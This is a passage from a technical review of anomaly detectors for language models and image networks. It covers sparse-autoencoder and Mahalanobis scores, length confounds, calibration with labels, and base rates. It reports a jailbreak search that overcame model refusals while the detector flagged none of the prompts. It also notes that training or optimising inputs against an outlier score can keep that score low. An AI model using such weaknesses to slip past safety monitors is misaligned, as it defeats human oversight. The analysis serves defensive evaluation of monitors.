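Chen and colleagues also tested their detector on harmless topics missing from the reference data. They added about 54,000 examples from two collections, one of everyday situations to complete and the other of conversations where people ask an assistant for help. With these examples, the AUROC of FreqMask-KM ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. It was below 0.5 on three models, so the detector tended to rank harmless inputs as more anomalous than unsafe ones. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe inputs, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones.

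The new topics probably don't explain the whole fall. The share of unsafe inputs caught at that threshold also dropped, from 67.5% to 5.1% on Ministral, even though the threshold depends only on familiar safe data. The earlier figure gives the three kinds of anomaly equal weight, while the later one pools all the unsafe inputs. A large collection of unsafe inputs that the detector mostly misses would lower the pooled figure, with or without new topics.

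Scores from different clusters are not on the same scale. On LLaMA3, a single threshold flagged 5% of safe inputs overall, but among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe inputs, it flagged none of those inputs in 71 clusters and more than half in seven others. The builder could reduce this problem without labels by converting each score to an empirical p-value within its cluster, as with subspaces of different sizes.

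Chen and colleagues instead used labels to rescale the scores. For an input in cluster $c$ with score $s$, the new score is

$$g=a_c\,s+b_c .$$

They fit $a_c$ and $b_c$ by logistic regression on 1% of the unsafe inputs, 1% of the new harmless inputs and half of the familiar safe inputs. When a cluster has few labelled examples, the fit stays close to values estimated from all clusters together. Different values of $b_c$ can move whole clusters up or down the ranking, and a negative $a_c$ reverses the ranking within a cluster. Rescaling every cluster in the same way, by contrast, would not change the AUROC.

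After this calibration, the two SAE methods reached an AUROC of 0.962 to 0.990. FreqMask-KM flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless inputs at the same kind of threshold. The Gaussian mixture also improved, to 0.901 to 0.985, and a supervised probe reached 0.953 to 0.981 in the same comparison. One per cent of the unsafe data is still about 3,100 labelled examples. With only about ten, FreqMask-KM reached an AUROC of 0.730 to 0.892.

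The calibration works well because the unsafe inputs and the new harmless inputs fall into different clusters. Depending on the model, half of the unsafe inputs fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones fell into one to three. These two groups of clusters did not overlap in any model. The detector can therefore learn from the labels which clusters are dangerous, even where the distance within a cluster is uninformative.

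This makes the calibrated detector a partly supervised classifier. The test used the same two harmless collections and the same kinds of unsafe input as the labelled sample, so it doesn't show how the detector would handle a third topic. Adding a few harmless examples of the new topic to the reference data may be a simpler remedy, as it was for the Swahili conversations described earlier, and requires no labelled attacks.

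The uncalibrated detector also failed on a new attack, in which Chen and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that overcome a model's refusal. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to LLaMA3 and 47 of 50 to Qwen2-1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them. The search did not use the outlier score, so the attack was not designed to evade the detector, although Chen and colleagues present the result as the usual weakness of a fixed defence against an attacker who adapts.

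### What the theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much safe data FreqMask-KM needs. It compares the detector fitted to $n$ safe inputs with an ideal version that has the cluster means and mask that unlimited safe data would give. Both use the same threshold. The theorem bounds the share of new safe inputs on which they give different verdicts:

$$P(\text{different verdicts})\le\eta+L\left(\rho+C\sqrt{\frac{s}{n\pi}}\right).$$

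Here $\eta$ is the share of new safe inputs that the two versions assign to different clusters, and $\rho$ is the error in the cluster means caused by dividing the data differently. $L$ measures how many safe scores lie close to the threshold. $s$ is the largest number of masked features that vary within any one cluster, and $\pi$ is the smallest cluster's share of the data. $C$ depends on the spread of the features and, weakly, on the number of clusters.

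The square root shrinks as the data grow, and it depends on $s$ instead of the full number of SAE features. In this respect a detector can avoid the curse of dimensionality if only a few features vary within each cluster. The total number of features $D$ matters for finding the right mask, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{8}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{4D}{\delta},$$

where $\gamma$ is the gap in frequency between the last feature in the mask and the first one outside it, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Because $D$ is inside a logarithm, doubling the number of features adds little to the requirement.

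The gap $\gamma$ is a greater obstacle. With about 165,000 safe inputs for fitting, 16,384 features and $\delta=0.05$, the theorem requires a gap of at least 2.6 percentage points. The LLaMA3 mask has 400 features, and an average input activates 66 features in total, so the 400th most frequent feature can be active on at most 16.5% of inputs. The nearly 16,000 remaining features are no more frequent than that, so at most six of the gaps between their consecutive frequencies could be as wide as 2.6 points. The experiment therefore probably didn't meet this condition. Choosing a slightly different mask may do little harm in practice, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

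The theorem also leaves the clustering errors $\eta$ and $\rho$ unknown, and they could grow with the number of features. It assumes that the SAE was trained on separate data, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs on the same safe examples they used to fit the detector. Most importantly, the theorem does not cover unsafe inputs. The fitted detector could match the ideal one exactly while both miss every attack, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that local sparsity alone cannot rule this out.

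## How a detector can look good and still rank inputs wrongly

A detector can reach a high AUROC because the anomalies in a test are longer than the normal texts, or because someone used labelled anomalies to choose its settings. It can also rank anomalies below normal inputs even when its features separate the two. These faults affect both full-dimensional and low-dimensional scores, so they can distort any comparison between them.

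### Text length as a hidden clue

Saghir tested several scores on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with four kinds of anomaly: toxic chat messages, jailbreaks, hateful tweets and spam text messages. In three of the four collections, the anomalies averaged more than twice as many tokens as the normal texts. To remove this difference, Saghir sorted the texts into bins by length and drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin.

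One of the scores, Input-D²H, measures how widely a text's token vectors scatter around their mean in each layer, and how far the average of the most-attended tokens moves between layers. Low values count as anomalous. The table shows how much of the score's success came from text length.

| Anomalies | Average length relative to normal texts | AUROC, all texts | AUROC, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
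| Toxic chat messages | 2.29 | 0.678 | 0.504 |
| Jailbreaks | 3.27 | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| Hateful tweets | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.514 |
| Spam | 2.34 | 0.919 | 0.530 |

Saghir doesn't explain why this score depends on length, but massive activations could be the reason. Suppose the first token's vector has length $M$ and the other vectors are tiny by comparison. In a text of $T$ tokens, the vectors' average distance from their mean is then about $2M/T$. Doubling the number of tokens halves this scatter whatever the text is about, which alone would make long texts look anomalous.

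On spam, matching for length lowered a score based on distances to reference examples only from 0.890 to 0.828. It raised a score based on changes between layers from 0.528 to 0.805, apparently because differences in length had been hiding that score's signal. Only 30% of the spam collection remained after matching, and the matched results apply only to lengths that spam and ordinary messages share. If spam in deployment is also long, length is a real clue, but counting tokens would be a way to use it with much less computation.

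### A farther centre and a tighter group

Matching lengths did not correct the backward ranking of hateful tweets described in the first section. On those tweets, a classifier trained on labels reached an AUROC of 0.644, while the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.444. Both used the same nine features, which summarise how activations change across layers, including how much their direction turns from one layer to the next. For toxic chat messages, the AUROCs were 0.656 for the classifier and 0.457 for the Mahalanobis distance.

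To see how this can happen, let $\mu$ be the reference mean, $P$ the inverse of the reference covariance (with a small constant added to the variances first), and $q(x)=(x-\mu)^\top P(x-\mu)$ the squared distance. For any group $G$ of inputs with mean $\nu_G$ and covariance $C_G$,

$$\mathbb{E}_G[q(x)]=\underbrace{(\nu_G-\mu)^\top P(\nu_G-\mu)}_{\text{distance of the group's centre}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(PC_G)}_{\text{spread around that centre}} .$$

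The formula follows from writing $x-\mu$ as $(x-\nu_G)+(\nu_G-\mu)$ and expanding the square, since the cross term averages to zero. It holds for groups of any shape.

Anomalies can be centred away from the normal mean and still be closer to it on average than normal inputs are, if they are similar enough to each other. Suppose nine independent Gaussian features have mean 0 and variance 1 in normal data. In the anomalies, one feature has mean 1, and all nine have variance 0.8. The average squared distance from the normal mean is 9 for normal inputs but only $1+9\times0.8=8.2$ for anomalies. The distance has an AUROC of about 0.45, while the shifted feature alone has an AUROC of 0.77.

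Saghir found this pattern for toxic messages and hateful tweets. The middle columns below give the anomalous group's value minus the normal group's value, on texts Saghir had not used to develop the features.

| Anomalies | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hateful tweets | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
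| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

For the last column, Saghir scaled the distance of every anomalous vector from the anomalous group's centre by the same factor, so that the spread terms of the two groups were equal. This raised the AUROC for toxic messages and hateful tweets but lowered it for spam, where the wide spread of the anomalies had been helping the detector. The change for jailbreaks was too uncertain to interpret because there were only 18 texts of each kind. Nobody could use this adjustment in a real detector, because it requires knowing which inputs are anomalous.

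Even a higher average distance doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In a collection of online comments, equalising the spread gave the toxic comments a higher average squared distance than the normal ones, but the AUROC was only 0.488. A few distant points can raise an average without improving the ranking of the rest.

Small differences in spread matter more as dimensions are added. With 4,096 independent features of variance 1, if anomalies have 1% less variance in each, their average squared distance falls by 41. This cancels the increase from a shift of 6.4 standard deviations in one feature. A sum of squared z-scores has the same weakness, though the largest single z-score would still reveal the shift.

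Changing the distance may not help either. When Saghir treated ironic tweets as anomalies, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.435 and the average distance to the ten nearest reference tweets had an AUROC of 0.415, both worse than chance. But in ten further collections, the Mahalanobis distance was clearly better than chance on five and neither clearly better nor clearly worse on the other five. Saghir did not find out why some anomalous groups are tighter. Insults, for example, may simply resemble each other more than ordinary messages do.

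### Choosing settings with labelled anomalies

Anyone with labels can fix a backward ranking by reversing the score, which turns an AUROC of 0.444 into 0.556. But the detector then depends on labelled anomalies, and its AUROC no longer measures how well it works with reference data alone. Reporting the better of the two directions also rules out an AUROC below 0.5. When Saghir chose the direction for each task on a separate labelled sample, the average AUROC over the four tasks rose from 0.575 to 0.625. Saghir calls this version semi-supervised.

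Choosing the direction or layer with the highest test AUROC can make a useless score look informative. Suppose a score is pure noise and the test contains 100 normal inputs and 100 anomalies. Its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Choosing the better of the two directions gives an average of 0.53, and choosing the best of 32 independent layers instead gives about 0.58. Real layers are correlated, so chance alone adds less than this, but layers also differ in how well they detect a particular anomaly, which further raises the best layer's AUROC.

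Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, found that different anomalies in medical images are easiest to detect at different depths of a network. Picking the best layer for each anomaly therefore uses information that a deployed detector lacks. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, picked settings this way when comparing 40 detectors, mainly on photographs of skin lesions that also showed ink marks or colour charts. Most detectors were better at detecting these objects when their colour was similar to the lesions'. At some layers, however, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black.

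Their figures are less useful for choosing the best detector. On a ResNet-18, they tried 330 settings for the nearest-neighbour distance, 66 for the Mahalanobis distance and one for the classifier's highest output probability. Reporting each detector's best result favours detectors tried with more settings. The same bias can affect comparisons between full-dimensional and subspace scores, because a subspace detector usually has extra settings, such as the number of directions, clusters or features in a mask.

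The best detector can score much higher than a typical one, but identifying it requires labelled anomalies. Johnston and colleagues list the mean and best AUROC on each dataset for the models with a trusted and an untrusted persona. For Llama on text sentiment, the mean was 0.528 and the best was 0.741. For Mistral on whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the mean was 0.736 and the best was 0.957.

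Some papers report results for detectors tuned on anomalies separately from results for unsupervised detectors. *DUO* (2026) describes a detector that uses the internal features of an image-generating model. Using a separate set of anomalies to choose the features raised its average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.920, and the paper excludes that version from its comparison with unsupervised methods.

Tuning on separate anomalies avoids reusing the test data, but the result still depends on which anomalies are used. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several image detectors on different sets of anomalies and found that even the detectors' ranking could change. If the tuning anomalies resemble the test anomalies, the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in the first version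 of the OpenOOD benchmark, where the anomalies available for training shared classes with the test anomalies.

Mondal and colleagues instead leave some classes out of the training data, train new copies of the network on the rest, and tune the detector to flag the missing classes. This requires no anomalies from outside the dataset, but it requires retraining and assumes that real anomalies will resemble an unfamiliar class from the same dataset.

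Choosing a detector without labels is difficult. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested seven ways to do it on 39 tasks, with 297 combinations of detector and settings to choose from. None was useful in practice, because the chosen combinations did no better than one good detector with random settings.

Combining all the layers avoids having to choose one. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) reports that combined scores matched the best single layer and sometimes beat it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier predict a shortlist of detectors for a new image network from the geometry of its features. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best one available than any fixed choice did. But a user would still need labelled anomalies to find the best detector on the shortlist.

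### When anomalies are rare

The toy detector in the first section raised mostly false alarms because anomalies were rare. In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are anomalous, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}} .$$

A detector that catches 46% of anomalies at a 5% false positive rate performs about as well as the Mahalanobis distance and the simpler sparse-autoencoder method did on unsafe responses. In a benchmark with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs, 90% of its alarms are real. If only one input in 1,000 is anomalous, 100,000 inputs produce 46 real alarms and 4,995 false ones, so 0.9% of its alarms are real. Harmless new topics, which raised the false positive rate of the masked scores, would lower this share further.

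For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.046%, or one normal input in 2,200. AUROC barely reflects performance at that level, because false positive rates below 0.046% make up less than 1/2,000 of the area it measures. The threshold is also hard to set, because only about five of 10,000 held-out normal inputs would score above it.

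### Whether an outlier score answers the right question

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring rules cannot fix OOD detection, because the user wants to know whether an input came from a different source, and a distance only measures how far the input's activations are from the reference activations.

A more accurate model of the normal data can make detection worse. In one example, normal inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies have mean 2 and the same variance. Scoring inputs by their distance from the true mean gives an AUROC of 0.86. Measuring distance from a point far to the left models the normal data poorly, but it ranks larger values as more anomalous and raises the AUROC to 0.92. If the anomalies had mean −2 instead, the same point would give an AUROC of 0.08, so this choice is useful only if you already know which side the anomalies are on.

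Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in a ResNet-50. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix. The fit to normal images got steadily worse, but anomaly detection improved.

Li and colleagues also tried giving a classifier an extra class for everything unfamiliar. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. They conclude that this approach works only when the examples of the extra class resemble the anomalies that occur later.

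Flagging unfamiliar inputs may not be the right goal. Li and colleagues point out that a hospital may want a classifier to work on images from another hospital's scanner rather than reject them. Anthony and colleagues reply that some changes hide the evidence a model needs, so rejecting the image is the right response. In their skin images, purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

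An outlier score can help people choose which inputs to review even if it doesn't measure exactly what the user wants to know. In the example with rare anomalies, reviewers who read all 5,041 flagged inputs would find 46 anomalies, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size. Johnston and colleagues also suggest using a detector to discard suspicious training examples. False alarms may do little harm there, since they would remove only a few per cent of the normal examples.

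Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CHILD*, simulated review by doctors on four collections of medical images, using the benchmark's labels as the doctors' answers. Their system could request labels for at most 5% of the images, and it chose those that scored just on the normal side of an estimated boundary. It then adjusted later scores based on how closely new images resembled the reviewed ones. The average AUROC rose from 75.5% to 81.9%. But when the system picked images at random and used their labels in the same way, the AUROC was 81.4%, so nearly all the improvement came from having labels rather than from using the score to choose the images.

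Reviewers also can't correct mistakes they never see. *PairAudit* (2026) points out that adding one case to a fixed review budget means leaving another out. A score that ranks anomalies below ordinary inputs could therefore fill the queue with ordinary inputs and leave the anomalies unread. Training a model or optimising its inputs against an outlier score can also shape activations so that the score stays low. Reviewing some randomly chosen inputs would help expose these failures. But if one input in 1,000 is anomalous, reviewers would need to read about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one anomaly.
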